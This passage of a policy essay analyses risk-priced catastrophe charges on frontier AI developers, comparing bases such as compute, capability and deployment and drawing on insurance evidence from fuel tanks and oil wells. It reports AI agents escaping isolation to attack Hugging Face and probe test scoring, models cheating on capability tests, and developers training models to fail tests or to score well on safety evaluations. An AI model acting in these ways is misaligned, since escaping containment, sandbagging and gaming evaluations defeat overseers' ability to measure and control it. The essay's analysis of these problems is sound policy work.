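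This helps a developer that is short of cash but has good prospects. It doesn't help one whose work costs more than it could earn, because investors would mark its shares down as soon as the government announced the charge. Valuations are also uncertain. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and soon fell to about $99, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). A research firm quoted by Business Today thought the company was worth only $150bn, in which case $70bn would buy almost half of it.

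Developers who pay in shares still have a financial reason to be careful if the amount depends on risk, since a careful developer would hand over $20bn of stock instead of $100bn. A one-time tax that took the same percentage of every company would not give them that reason. A state that owned 38% of a developer would also lose money whenever its regulators stopped a release.

### What a cap does to incentives

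Capping the charge at what a developer can afford may make the most dangerous developers careless, although it seems the simplest solution. Suppose the disaster in the running example were four times as likely, making the expected loss $400bn without precautions and $80bn with them.

| What the developer keeps, in $bn | Without precautions | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Full expected-loss premium | −250 | 40 |
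| Premium capped at 70 | 80 | 50 |
| Premium capped at 150 | 0 | 40 |
| A quarter of expected loss | 50 | 100 |

With a cap of $70bn, the developer pays the same whether or not it takes the precautions, so it skips them. The run then costs society $250bn, when a careful run would have gained society $40bn. This is the judgment-proof problem again, except that the cap, rather than the developer's assets, limits what it pays.

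A cap at the run's full $150bn earnings does no such damage, because a careless developer would keep nothing. The damage occurs when the cap is low enough to leave a careless developer with a profit, as caps are usually meant to do. Even a cap at full earnings could fail if the developer had another reason to go ahead, such as learning something useful for its next model.

Charging every developer a quarter of its expected loss would still reward care, but it would also allow runs that shouldn't happen. For example, a careful run that earned $60bn would leave the developer with $10bn and cost society $50bn.

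### Moving abroad

A developer that can't afford the charge may be able to leave the country. Faivre and Cen warn that taxes on data centres' electricity or water could lead AI companies to move their computing abroad in search of the lowest rates. Unlike a country that loses a factory causing local pollution, which at least gets cleaner air, a country that drives away a dangerous AI developer loses revenue and control over safety while its people still face the risk of extinction.

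A large country could charge foreign developers for access to its customers. Each developer would then compare the charge with what it earned there. If a developer earned $35bn of its $70bn revenue in the United States, an American charge of $40bn would make it give up its American customers and carry on elsewhere. It can therefore take a much smaller charge to drive a developer out of a country than to shut it down.

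Governments also have different reasons to charge. The table values each life at $10m but varies whose lives the government counts.

| Lives counted | Price of extinction | Risk at which the charge reaches $70bn |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the world | $80 quadrillion | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 340 million Americans | $3.4 quadrillion | 1 in 49,000 |
| A country of 10 million people | $100tn | 1 in 1,400 |

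At a risk of 1 in 100,000, a government that cared only about Americans would put the expected harm at $34bn and welcome a business earning $70bn, even though the expected harm to the whole world would be $800bn. A small country that counted only its own people would accept far greater risks, which could attract developers that no other country would host.

### Rivalry between states

Competition makes these incentives worse. If a rival will build the dangerous system anyway, a country that stops its own developers gives up the earnings without removing the danger. Guerreiro and colleagues cite an unpublished manuscript by Lian and Schaab (2026), *Regulating AI in the Grip of International Competition*, as showing how strategic interactions between countries shape their incentives to regulate. They call international cooperation essential when AI's harms cross borders.

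*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a similar race between two firms. In one pattern of play, the leader pulls a chosen distance ahead of what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. But under certain conditions on how firms discount the future, the only equilibrium once safety has kept up is for both to race forever. Racing remains an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI possibly could, so spending more on safety may not end the race. Development has no direct cost in the model, and a premium would add one. But if only one country charged it, the other country's firm could keep racing without paying it.

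American policy groups disagree about how much regulation weakens a country in this competition. ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026) argues that compliance takes engineers and capital from Western firms while Chinese competitors face no comparable burden at home. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) counters that China has regulated AI since 2021, including recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, and has still caught up, though it doesn't claim that the rules caused this. The generative AI rules mainly aimed to control what models produce for the public, and a company can comply with that and stay in business. China's experience is therefore good evidence that a country can compete under ordinary regulation, but it is little guide to the effects of a charge larger than a company's revenue.

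The race argument also weakens as the risk rises. If one American run carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction, the expected loss to Americans alone would be $3.4tn. The United States would gain by stopping the run even if China did not stop its own, provided that the American run added to the danger and the military value of going first was less than $3.4tn. The same applies to China, which would lose even more people. The dilemma is worst when the risk is small enough for each country to accept if it counts only its own losses but too large for the world as a whole, or when the two governments disagree about whether the risk is that small.

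Lancieri, in *AI regulation*, describes how both companies and countries act strategically in the contest over AI rules. A developer has an incentive to exaggerate how easily it could leave. Anthropic's commitments to partners such as Amazon and Google would be expensive to abandon, but it could sign its next contracts elsewhere.

### Banning openly

If a charge would shut down the industry, a legislature could pass a ban instead. In the United States, Congress probably has the power to do this. The Supreme Court upheld a prohibitive tax on state banknotes in *Veazie Bank v. Fenno* (1869), partly because Congress could have restricted the notes directly. In *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture* (1922), it struck down a tax on companies that employed children, because Congress was using the tax to regulate child labor, which the Court then thought was beyond Congress's power. Congress can regulate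 interstate commerce, which almost certainly includes frontier AI, so it shouldn't need to use a tax to impose a ban.

A prohibitive charge would be politically tempting because, according to Faivre and Cen, tax bills could avoid a Senate filibuster. But it might not qualify for that route, since a tax that ends the activity it taxes raises no revenue, and Senate rules let members object to provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental.

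A charge also lets legislators avoid saying that they want to stop anything, because they can vote for a formula and leave the agency to estimate the probability. If a catastrophe is valued at $8 quadrillion and the agency later raises its estimate from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000, the charge would rise from $8bn to $80bn. That would close a developer the size of Anthropic without another vote. The justices who demanded clear authorisation in the tariff case would probably demand it here. Congress could provide it by setting a maximum risk in law, banning any run above it and charging a premium for those below.

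## What to levy the charge on: compute, capability or deployment

An agency cannot measure risk directly, so it has to calculate each developer's bill from a quantity it can measure, called the charge base. This could be, for example, the computation used in training, a model's score on a test, or the amount of use the developer sells.

Faivre and Cen say that the base of a corrective tax should be observable, close to the harmful activity, and something the payer can still reduce. This suggests three tests for the base of an AI catastrophe charge: it should rise and fall with the risk, the agency should be able to measure it before any harm occurs, and it should fall when a developer takes more care. The third test is stricter than Faivre and Cen's requirement that the payer can reduce the base, because a developer can reduce most bases by doing less, without taking more care.

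### The nuclear indemnity fee

The fee that American reactor operators pay for their federal indemnity is easy to measure but doesn't reward care. Under the NRC's *§ 140.7 Fees*, an operator with an indemnity between $400m and $500m pays $30 a year for each megawatt of thermal capacity, the heat the reactor is licensed to produce. The rate falls in steps to $6 for an indemnity below $100m, and the minimum fee is $100 a year. At the top rate, the operator of a 3,000-megawatt reactor would owe $90,000 a year.

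Congress set the $30 rate in 1957, and consumer prices have risen more than tenfold since. Large reactors have also needed little or no federal indemnity since the early 1980s, when operators' own insurance and mutual guarantees grew to cover the full liability the law allows.

Thermal capacity is somewhat related to risk, since a more powerful reactor holds more radioactive material. The licence also records the capacity before the plant opens. But Trout objects that a fee based on capacity can reward an operator only for choosing a smaller reactor, not for making a reactor of the same size safer.

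Operators also buy private liability insurance. According to the NRC, sites with one reactor paid an average of about $1.1m for it in 2025, or 12 times the $90,000 indemnity fee. This premium can reflect how the operator runs the plant. American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* explains that the insurance pool's engineers inspect sites partly to gather information for rating them.

### Compute

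Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Lawmakers already use it to decide which developers have extra duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the frontier AI laws in New York and California set their thresholds at 10²⁶. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, note that President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, also used compute thresholds.

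Compute is the easiest of the three bases to measure in advance. A developer has to reserve chips before a large run, so it knows roughly how many operations it will use. Irwin and colleagues say large cloud companies already record how much computation their customers use and whether it is for training models or running them. But some developers own their data centres, so the agency couldn't always rely on an independent supplier's records.

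Training compute is only a rough guide to risk. Larger general-purpose models can usually do more, including more harm, but a small specialised model can also be dangerous. The revoked order set its threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at 10²³ operations, one-thousandth of the threshold for other models.

Sammet and Wale propose a tax based on a model's number of parameters (its adjustable values) multiplied by the amount of its training data. Since the compute needed to train a language model is roughly proportional to this product, their tax would work much like a compute charge. In their example, a model with 175bn parameters and 45 terabytes of training text would owe $1bn, about 200 times what they estimate it cost to train. A small model that detects skin cancer would owe almost nothing.

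They prefer a tax proportional to model size over one that rises sharply near a supposedly dangerous size. Suppose the tax at that size were $1tn, and somebody then found a way to get the same abilities from a model half as large. A proportional tax on the smaller model would be $500bn, which would still stop anyone from training it, whereas a steep one might be only $1m.

Thresholds create a similar problem. If a charge of $1bn per 10²⁵ operations applied to the whole run once it passed a threshold of 10²⁶, a developer planning to exceed the threshold by 1% could save $10.1bn by trimming the run to the threshold. If the charge applied only to operations above the threshold, trimming would save $0.1bn.

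#### Why compute thresholds go out of date

Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less compute. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the compute a language model needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that rate has continued, a developer could now match a model from mid-2024 with about an eleventh of the compute. Matching a model trained with 10²⁶ operations then would take about 9 × 10²⁴ now. The new model would fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, although the original used ten times that many.

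A compute charge would give developers another reason to look for these savings. Bornstein and Bedi (2026) argue in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that American limits on chip exports pushed the Chinese developer DeepSeek to find ways to match frontier models at much lower cost. They want a market in computing allowances to encourage the same efficiency elsewhere, which would save energy and help smaller companies compete. But a developer that halved the compute its model needs would then pay a smaller charge for the same risk.

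Effective compute is meant to solve this problem by multiplying the number of operations by a factor for algorithmic efficiency, relative to a starting year. If a new method needs a quarter as many operations, its factor is four, and a run of 10²⁶ operations counts as 4 × 10²⁶. Trout would have a government body estimate the factor. If that body used an industry average, a developer with a secret method twice as efficient as its rivals' would pay half what it should. The agency could instead set a factor for each developer, but it would have to learn some of the developers' most valuable secrets.

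Training compute also leaves out the computation a model does after training. Many models now give better answers when they do more computation on each question, so a model can become more capable without further training. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI uses about 10²⁷ operations a year to answer prompts, roughly as many as it takes to train a frontier model. Their estimate assumes that a prompt and its answer together average 750 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), and they expect reasoning models to use more. A charge on training alone could therefore miss at least as much computation as it counted.

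A charge on compute does the least to reward care. Keeping a model isolated, guarding it against theft and monitoring its use don't reduce the number of operations in training, and training it to refuse dangerous requests increases that number. If a careful developer used 5% more compute for this purpose, a $20bn charge would rise by $1bn. The agency could exempt safety training, but developers would then try to describe ordinary training as safety work. Faivre and Cen also worry that taxing all training would discourage companies from doing useful further training on other firms' models.

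### Capability

A charge on capability would track the danger more closely than one on compute, and developers couldn't reduce it by training more efficiently. The main difficulty is measuring capability. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, reports each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time.

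In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if the model's cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Another way of scoring the cheating gave 71 hours. METR didn't consider the figures robust. The table shows what OpenAI would owe under two possible schedules.

| Time horizon | Charge at $1bn per hour | Charge at $2bn per doubling above one hour |
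|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | $11.3bn | $7.0bn |
| 71 hours | $71bn | $12.3bn |
| 270 hours | $270bn | $16.2bn |

The proportional charge varies about 24-fold, and the highest charge is well above the $150bn that the developer in the running example would earn. Charging by doublings reduces the variation to a factor of 2.3. But that schedule would be right only if each doubling added the same expected harm, and nobody knows whether it does.

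It is also unclear how a risk charge should treat a model that cheats on a test. A customer who wants a task done honestly would count cheating as failure, but an agency concerned about losing control of AI might see it as a warning, since a model that breaks the rules of a test might break other rules. If the agency counted cheating as failure, a model could lower its developer's charge by cheating on tasks it could have completed honestly.

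Time horizons are also becoming harder to measure as models improve. METR says that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. If the agency collected a charge before training, it would have to base it on a forecast, because there would be no model to test yet.

#### Developers' own danger thresholds

The agency could instead charge for specific dangerous abilities, for which some developers already set thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has High and Critical levels for abilities such as hacking. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, and in September it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level.

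Suppose the charge were $5bn for a High model and $50bn for a Critical one. OpenAI would have paid $5bn for being cautious about GPT-5.3-Codex, and classifying Astra as Critical rather than High would have cost it another $45bn. Developers write these thresholds and decide when a model has crossed them. A charge would give them a reason to raise the thresholds or interpret the evidence more favourably, so the agency would need its own definitions and testers.

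Even then, a developer might hide what its model could do. It could withhold tools that help the model perform well, or train the model to fail certain tests. At a charge of $1bn per hour of time horizon, hiding half of a 71-hour horizon would save the developer $35.5bn without making anyone safer. That is more than the $30bn cost of the precautions in the running example.

A developer's advertising could expose some attempts to understate what its model can do. Faivre and Cen suggest using companies' marketing to decide which companies count as AI businesses, since a company that exaggerated its use of AI would then pay more tax. Similarly, a developer that told customers its model could work alone for a week would struggle to convince the agency that the model could work alone for only an afternoon. But advertising would not reveal a model's ability to help make a pathogen, because no developer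 advertises that.

Some precautions, such as removing information about pathogens from the training data, reduce a model's dangerous abilities. Others, such as guarding the model against theft, leave its abilities unchanged. The agency could test models with their safeguards switched on and charge less for those that refused dangerous requests, but someone who stole a model might be able to remove its safeguards.

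### Deployment

A government could also charge developers according to how much people use their models. Irwin and colleagues favour a token tax, a percentage surcharge on the price of tokens at the point of sale.

This proposal comes mainly from economists looking for new sources of revenue. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) consider what governments should tax if AI takes over much of human work, since most tax systems rely heavily on wages. They see a role for taxing tokens that consumers buy, but would exempt tokens that businesses use in production. They treat compute taxes as taxes on capital, which would discourage investment. Compute taxes might become more important later, if AI systems themselves used much of the economy's output.

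Those exemptions make sense for raising revenue but not for pricing risk. They rest on an economic theory about avoiding inefficient production, which doesn't justify exempting an input that endangers other people. An error by AI agents running a bank's payments could do far more damage than a student's request for help with an essay, but only the student would pay the tax. Korinek and Lockwood would also exempt AI development, where some of the greatest dangers may arise.

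Tokens are also hard to count. The number in a sentence depends on its language and on the software the model uses to divide text, and sellers can misreport how many they used. Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud company first check the count from outside. If that fails, it would apply an average figure for that type of model, and if that fails too, someone would inspect the system itself. But the cloud company is sometimes also the developer, and would then be checking the count that determines its own charge.

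In the running example, a token tax of about 13% on $150bn in sales would collect $20bn, the careful developer's expected loss. But a careless developer with the same sales would also pay $20bn. A developer that used its model only internally would pay nothing, as would one that released the weights for free. Irwin and colleagues describe applying token taxes to models that users run on their own computers as an unsolved problem.

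Faivre and Cen consider taxing data-centre compute instead, which would cover training as well as use. Developers that owned their data centres could avoid a sales tax, so the government would have to charge a fixed amount for each unit of computing, including those the owner uses itself. The tax would still not depend on what precautions a developer took.

Deployment can still be a reasonable base for the charge when harm grows with use. A model with a million users gives criminals more opportunities than one with a thousand. Faivre and Cen recommend charging closer to the developer for harm that begins in production and can't be undone, and give the release of frontier models without safeguards as an example.

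### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's systems breached Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated AI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test's scoring worked.

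A token tax would have collected nothing on those agents' output, because nobody bought it. A charge due on release would have come too late for any model OpenAI hadn't yet released. A charge on training compute would have come in time, but isolating the agents properly wouldn't have reduced it.

The agency could add the computation used in tests to the charge base, but that would penalise careful and careless tests alike. A better charge would depend on how well the developer contained its systems. Suppose a poorly isolated test had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10tn disaster, and good isolation would reduce that chance tenfold. The expected loss would fall from $1bn to $100m, so the charge should be $900m lower for a developer that isolated the test properly. The agency would also have to make important tests compulsory, or the developer could save even more by skipping them.

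### Whether imitators should pay less

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Sammet and Wale's proposal treated AI models too much like cars. A thousand motorists do about a thousand times as much harm to the climate as one, but the first company to train a much more capable model may add most of the danger, because it advances the frontier and shows others what is possible. Once such a model exists, the commenter argued, charging a company $1bn to train a weaker one would make little difference to the risk of extinction.

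The reader suggested charging only for models above some fraction of the size of the leading model, such as 30%. Suppose the leading model measured 100 units of effective compute and the charge were $1bn for each unit above the threshold of 30. A developer would owe $70bn for a second model of 100 units and nothing for one of 25 units. If a new leading model then measured 300 units, the threshold would rise to 90, and a developer would owe only $10bn for another model of 100 units. Waiting for someone else to go first would therefore save the developer $60bn, which would weaken the incentive to race.

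But imitators can add risk. A second company might have worse security than the first, or publish weights that the first kept secret. More developers would also run more tests that could go wrong. Under the reader's formula, a model could become exempt because a rival had built something more dangerous, without being any safer itself. Each bill would also depend on the size of a rival's model, which the rival might not disclose.

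The agency could instead split the expected loss into the part from making a new capability available and the part from operating a dangerous model. Suppose these were $15bn and $5bn of the careful developer's $20bn expected loss. The first developer would pay $20bn and each equally careful imitator $5bn. Charging the first developer and three imitators the average of $8.75bn each would raise the same total, but the first developer would pay less than half its expected loss.

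The division would be hard to make when several developers were close behind the leader. If a rival would have reached the same capability two months later, the first developer only brought it forward by two months. The agency would have to estimate how much those two months would have helped in preparing defences. It would also have to divide the rest of the frontier risk among the developers, or each could blame the others for it.

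### Scale multiplied by a safety rating

Since none of the bases passes all three tests, the agency could combine compute with a safety rating:

Charge = effective compute × rate × safety rating

Suppose the training run in the running example used 50 units of effective compute, of 10²⁶ operations each, and the rate was $2bn per unit. A developer with no verified precautions would have a rating of 1 and pay $100bn. The precautions would lower its rating to 0.2 and its charge to $20bn. If the developer doubled the size of the run but took equally effective precautions, it would pay $40bn.

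The agency would set the rating by estimating how much each precaution reduced a particular danger. The figures below are hypothetical, but they add up to the expected losses in the running example.

| Source of expected loss, in $bn | Without precautions | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Escape during tests or use | 40 | 5 |
| Theft of the model | 30 | 5 |
| Misuse by customers | 30 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 20 |
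| Safety rating | 1.00 | 0.20 |

A developer that took every precaution except those against escape would have a rating of 0.55. It would pay $55bn instead of $20bn, so proper containment would be worth up to $35bn to it. A flat compute charge would not fall if the developer added containment.

The agency could revise the rating whenever the developer wanted to do something riskier with the model. If the careful developer decided to publish the weights, its security against theft would no longer matter and users could remove its safeguards against misuse. The expected loss would rise to at least $65bn, and the developer would owe another $45bn before publication, whereas a token tax would collect nothing for publishing the weights. The rating could also reflect whether the model advanced the frontier, so a careful imitator would be rated 0.05 and pay $5bn.

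Because the two parts are multiplied, an error in measuring compute also changes the reward for care. If algorithms became 11 times more efficient and the agency didn't update its factor, the same run would count as about 4.5 units. The charge would fall to about $9bn without precautions and $2bn with them. The developer would save only $7bn by taking them, so it would skip them. The agency therefore has to keep its measure of effective compute up to date even if its safety ratings are perfect.

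Developers would have a strong incentive to raise their ratings, since each hundredth of a point would be worth $1bn to the developer in the running example. As with safety benchmarks, developers might learn to score well without becoming much safer. Inspectors could make this harder by trying to break into the developer's systems or escape from its test environment, instead of giving credit for written policies.

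Ratings should also be able to exceed 1. If they were capped at 1, a specialised biology model that used only half a unit of compute would be charged at most $1bn, even if its expected loss were $20bn. A rating of 20 would correct that, but the agency would have to know that the model was dangerous, and it might never notice such a small run.

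## Whether firms take more care when risk is priced

No AI developer has yet paid a charge scaled to the risk of catastrophe, so the nearest evidence comes from petrol stations, oil wells, power plants and factories. Their operators faced prices that depended on the harm they were likely to do or had already done. A firm can respond to such a price by taking more care, doing less of the activity or closing down.

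### Underground fuel tanks

In the late 1980s the US government required owners of underground fuel tanks, mostly petrol stations, to have at least $1m of cover for leaks. Many states set up public funds to provide this cover. An owner typically paid $100 a year per tank, whatever the tank's age, material or history, and a fuel tax paid for the rest. Michigan's fund became insolvent, so from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance. Illinois and Indiana kept their funds.

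Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared the three states over 14 years. Private insurers, unlike the funds, charged less for safer equipment. One insurer, Zurich, charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A double wall added about $3,000 to the price of a tank, but over 30 years it would save the owner premiums with a present value of more than $5,300.

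| Leaks and spills per 100 sites a year | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Michigan's leak rate fell by 1.53 per 100 sites more than Illinois's. Yin and colleagues calculate that the switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400m in cleanup costs. That estimate may be too high, because Michigan began with older tanks and more leaks, so its rate had further to fall. If Michigan's rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.50 instead of 2.56. By that measure, the switch prevented about 2,000 leaks, which is still a reduction of more than a quarter.

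Insurance doesn't seem to have shrunk the industry, since sites closed at about the same pace in all three states. An extra $1,000 to $3,000 a year was small compared with the $100,000 or more it cost to acquire and develop a site. But the sites that closed in Michigan had leaked more than those that closed elsewhere, which explains about half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois. The other half came from sites that stayed open throughout, where the number of tanks more than 20 years old rose by 31% in Illinois and didn't change in Michigan. The new prices therefore seem to have changed both how much care owners took and which sites survived.

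The study has no direct records of the precautions owners bought, and more than half of the tanks in Illinois and Indiana have no recorded installation date. Owners in Michigan might also have reported fewer of their leaks, because Zurich raised a customer's premium by 10–20% after one. Yin and colleagues can't rule this out but doubt it, because hiding a leak risked a fine of $11,000 a day and inspectors checked the ground whenever an owner removed a tank. The larger problem is that only one state changed its policy, so something else in Michigan around 1995 could have contributed to the drop in leaks.

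Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, also found that insurance reduced leaks. They used annual state totals, which can't show how individual owners responded. They also argue for compulsory insurance on the practical ground that a regulator can more easily check whether a station has a policy than how it maintains its tanks.

Owners in Michigan, Illinois and Indiana had similar cover, but only those in Michigan paid less if they took precautions. This makes the comparison a fairly direct test of whether an AI premium should reward precautions with a lower price. The result suggests that a government indemnity with a premium based on compute alone would miss a real opportunity to improve safety. It doesn't show that insured firms are more careful than uninsured ones, because owners in all three states had cover.

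### Texas oil and gas producers

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied judgment-proof firms. A small oil producer in Texas could pump a well dry, go bankrupt and leave the state to plug it. Unplugged wells can contaminate groundwater.

In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every oil and gas producer to post a bond. Until then, most had paid $100 a year instead. Nearly all producers bought their bond from an insurer, which promised to pay the state if the producer failed and left environmental costs unpaid. According to Boomhower's 2015 thesis, *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, the annual premium was usually 1–2.5% of the bond's value, but it could exceed 10–15% for a producer with weak finances or a poor safety record. For five typical wells, a low-risk producer might pay $330 a year and a high-risk one $2,475.

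Each firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence. The renewal month depended on when the firm had first registered, so similar firms had to comply at different times during the year beginning in March 2002. That allowed Boomhower to separate the rule's effects from those of oil prices and other changes. The table, from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*, gives the percentage of firms that left the industry each year.

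| Firms by output | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5 | 28.3 | 8.4 |
| Second fifth | 9.9 | 22.1 | 6.6 |
| Middle fifth | 8.2 | 13.5 | 5.3 |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4 | 9.2 | 4.7 |
| Largest fifth | 7.0 | 7.1 | 4.3 |

Among the smallest 80% of firms, those that stayed in business cut their output by about 5%, while the largest firms didn't cut theirs. After the rule, departing firms abandoned 2.5 unplugged wells for every 100 leases they had operated, down from about 8. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that violations of water-protection rules also fell among small firms but not among large ones, and that the firms with the worst records left the market. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records.

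The bond therefore changed how much care firms took, how much they produced and which of them survived. The evidence on closures and output is the strongest of any study here, because firms couldn't choose when the rule reached them. The environmental results come mainly from comparing the years before and after the rule, although the large firms provide a useful check.

Most of the measured improvement was in plugging wells, a predictable job that an inspector can verify. The bonds were far too small to cover the worst accidents. A producer with up to ten wells could post a single bond of $25,000, while a blowout, an uncontrolled release of oil or gas, can cost tens of millions of dollars. Boomhower found that blowouts also fell substantially, but they were rare, so the evidence for that decline is weaker.

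An AI developer with $500bn that might cause $10tn of harm is in the same position as a small oil producer, because neither could pay for the harm it might cause. The Texas study supports the prediction that such firms will respond most strongly to a charge they can't escape. When small producers in Texas left, larger firms with more to lose could take over the production, but no company could take over a frontier training run and pay for a $10tn disaster.

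Oil and gas producers have also gotten around the rules by transferring wells. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that owners often transfer low-earning wells, especially to firms with lower revenue, and that transferred wells are less likely to be plugged. Their data come from California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks to smaller, undercapitalized* (2026).

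Small bonds make it easier for firms to move wells to poorer companies. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* puts the typical cost of plugging a well at $20,000 to $180,000, but under the 2001 Texas rule a firm with more than 100 wells could cover them all with a $250,000 bond, or less than $2,500 each. *Managing Environmental Liability* finds that bonds were below the average cost of plugging abandoned wells in 11 of 13 states. An AI developer could likewise move a dangerous model to a poorer company, so a premium would have to apply to the model regardless of who owned it.

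### Power plants in Sweden

Sweden has charged large combustion plants for their nitrogen oxide emissions since 1992. The original rate was 40 kronor a kilogram, and the plants had to measure their emissions continuously. The government returns nearly all the money to the same plants in proportion to the useful energy they produce.

Suppose plants emit an average of 0.25kg per megawatt-hour. A plant that emits 300kg while producing 1,000 megawatt-hours pays 12,000 kronor and gets back 10,000, so it loses 2,000. If it cut its emissions to 200kg, it would pay 8,000 and come out 2,000 ahead. The refund hardly weakens the reward for cutting emissions, because it depends on how much energy the plant produces rather than on the plant's own pollution.

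Emissions per unit of energy roughly halved over the next 15 years. Lena Höglund Isaksson (2005), in *Abatement Costs in Response to the Swedish Charge on Nitrogen Oxide Emissions*, found that plants made many of the early cuts at little or no cost. Continuous measurement may have helped by showing operators how to adjust their boilers. If so, the requirement to measure caused some of the reduction usually credited to the price.

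The charge mainly affected how much care plants took. It gave plants as a group little reason to produce less energy or close, because they got the money back. This evidence is limited because nearly every large plant paid the charge, leaving no good comparison group, and many plants' permits also limited their emissions.

### Injuries at work

American employers generally have to insure their workers against injury. A large employer's premium depends mostly on its own past claims (experience rating), while a small employer's depends mostly on the average for its industry. John Ruser (1991), in *Workers' Compensation and Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, used this difference to study manufacturing plants as states changed benefits for injured workers. Higher benefits led to more injuries that kept people off work, but the increase was smaller at larger employers, which paid more of the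 cost of their own claims.

This suggests that experience rating made employers take more care. But large employers might instead have contested more claims or discouraged workers from reporting injuries. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi (1989) studied deaths, which are harder to hide. In *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation*, they compared death rates across American jobs and states and estimated that deaths at work would be at least a fifth higher without workers' compensation. We can't learn much from either study about whether employers cut production or closed.

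### Doubts about regulation by insurance

Some legal scholars doubt that insurers usually make their customers safer, a case Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz make in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). According to Trout's summary of the sceptics' examples, insurers have sold cover too cheaply to win customers, failed to coordinate with each other, and encouraged customers to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information.

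Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff (2025) apply these doubts to AI in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, which draws on cybersecurity. They and Daniel Woods had earlier found that lawyers who manage the response to a hack often tell investigators not to write a report, in case victims use it in court. Insurers then struggle to learn which safeguards failed, and so which ones they should reward with a discount.

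Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, see cyber insurance as an encouraging precedent. They write that firms strengthen their defences because insurers charge less for good security and refuse customers whose security is poor. But they don't compare insured firms with similar uninsured ones, so they show that insurers offer the incentive but not that firms respond to it. Their best example is from commercial property, where owners facing higher premiums installed new roofs. As with a double-walled tank, an insurer can inspect a roof and know roughly how much damage it prevents.

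A government that sold compulsory AI insurance wouldn't need to underprice it to win customers, but it would still have trouble with firms that follow safety rules only on paper or know more about their own risks than it does.

Trout tries to explain why insurance sometimes makes people safer and sometimes doesn't. In his framework, it does so only if the insurer's inspections, discounts and conditions outweigh the moral hazard. His employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has an interest in the answer, but he says it did not fund the paper.

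He expects it to help most with catastrophes that hurt people other than a firm's customers. Customers can stop buying a product that injures them, so the market already gives its maker some reason to be careful. That pressure is much weaker when the victims aren't customers. Whether insurers help in these cases depends on the risk, the customers, the type of insurer and how insurers compete.

For AI, Trout recommends a single specialist insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers it covers. It would cover catastrophes rather than routine losses, and a developer couldn't meet the insurance requirement through an insurer it owned alone. A single insurer would have no rivals to undercut it, which answers the complaint about underpricing. But the developers that owned it might all prefer a low estimate of the risk, and there would be no large losses to correct that estimate. Trout built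 the framework from past successes and failures, so it organises the evidence about insurance but doesn't independently test how AI developers would behave.

### Hazards without a record

In the early 1990s, Michigan had well over 1,500 fuel leaks a year, so an insurer that gave discounts for equipment that didn't work would soon lose money and change its prices. Texas could count abandoned wells, and Swedish plants measured their emissions continuously. The precautions were also familiar, since engineers already knew that steel tanks rust and that cement seals a well.

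An agency pricing AI catastrophes would have neither advantage. In the running example, a careless training run has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. After 100 such runs, there would still be a 37% chance that no disaster had occurred. The agency could give discounts for useless precautions for decades before a disaster exposed the mistake, and that disaster might leave no one alive to correct the prices.

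Developers would probably spend money on whatever lowered their premium, since existing studies have found that firms in several industries did so. Whether they would become safer depends on how closely the premium follows the true risk.

### Lowering the score without lowering the risk

Suppose the developer in the running example could spend $2bn training its model to behave well on the agency's tests and writing convincing safety documents. This would earn the same rating as the $30bn precautions but leave the chance of disaster at 1%.

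| In $bn | No precautions | Real precautions | Improved score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings from the run | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Spending on precautions or on the score | 0 | 30 | 2 |
| Premium | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Developer keeps | 50 | 100 | 128 |
| True expected loss | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Society's gain | 50 | 100 | 48 |

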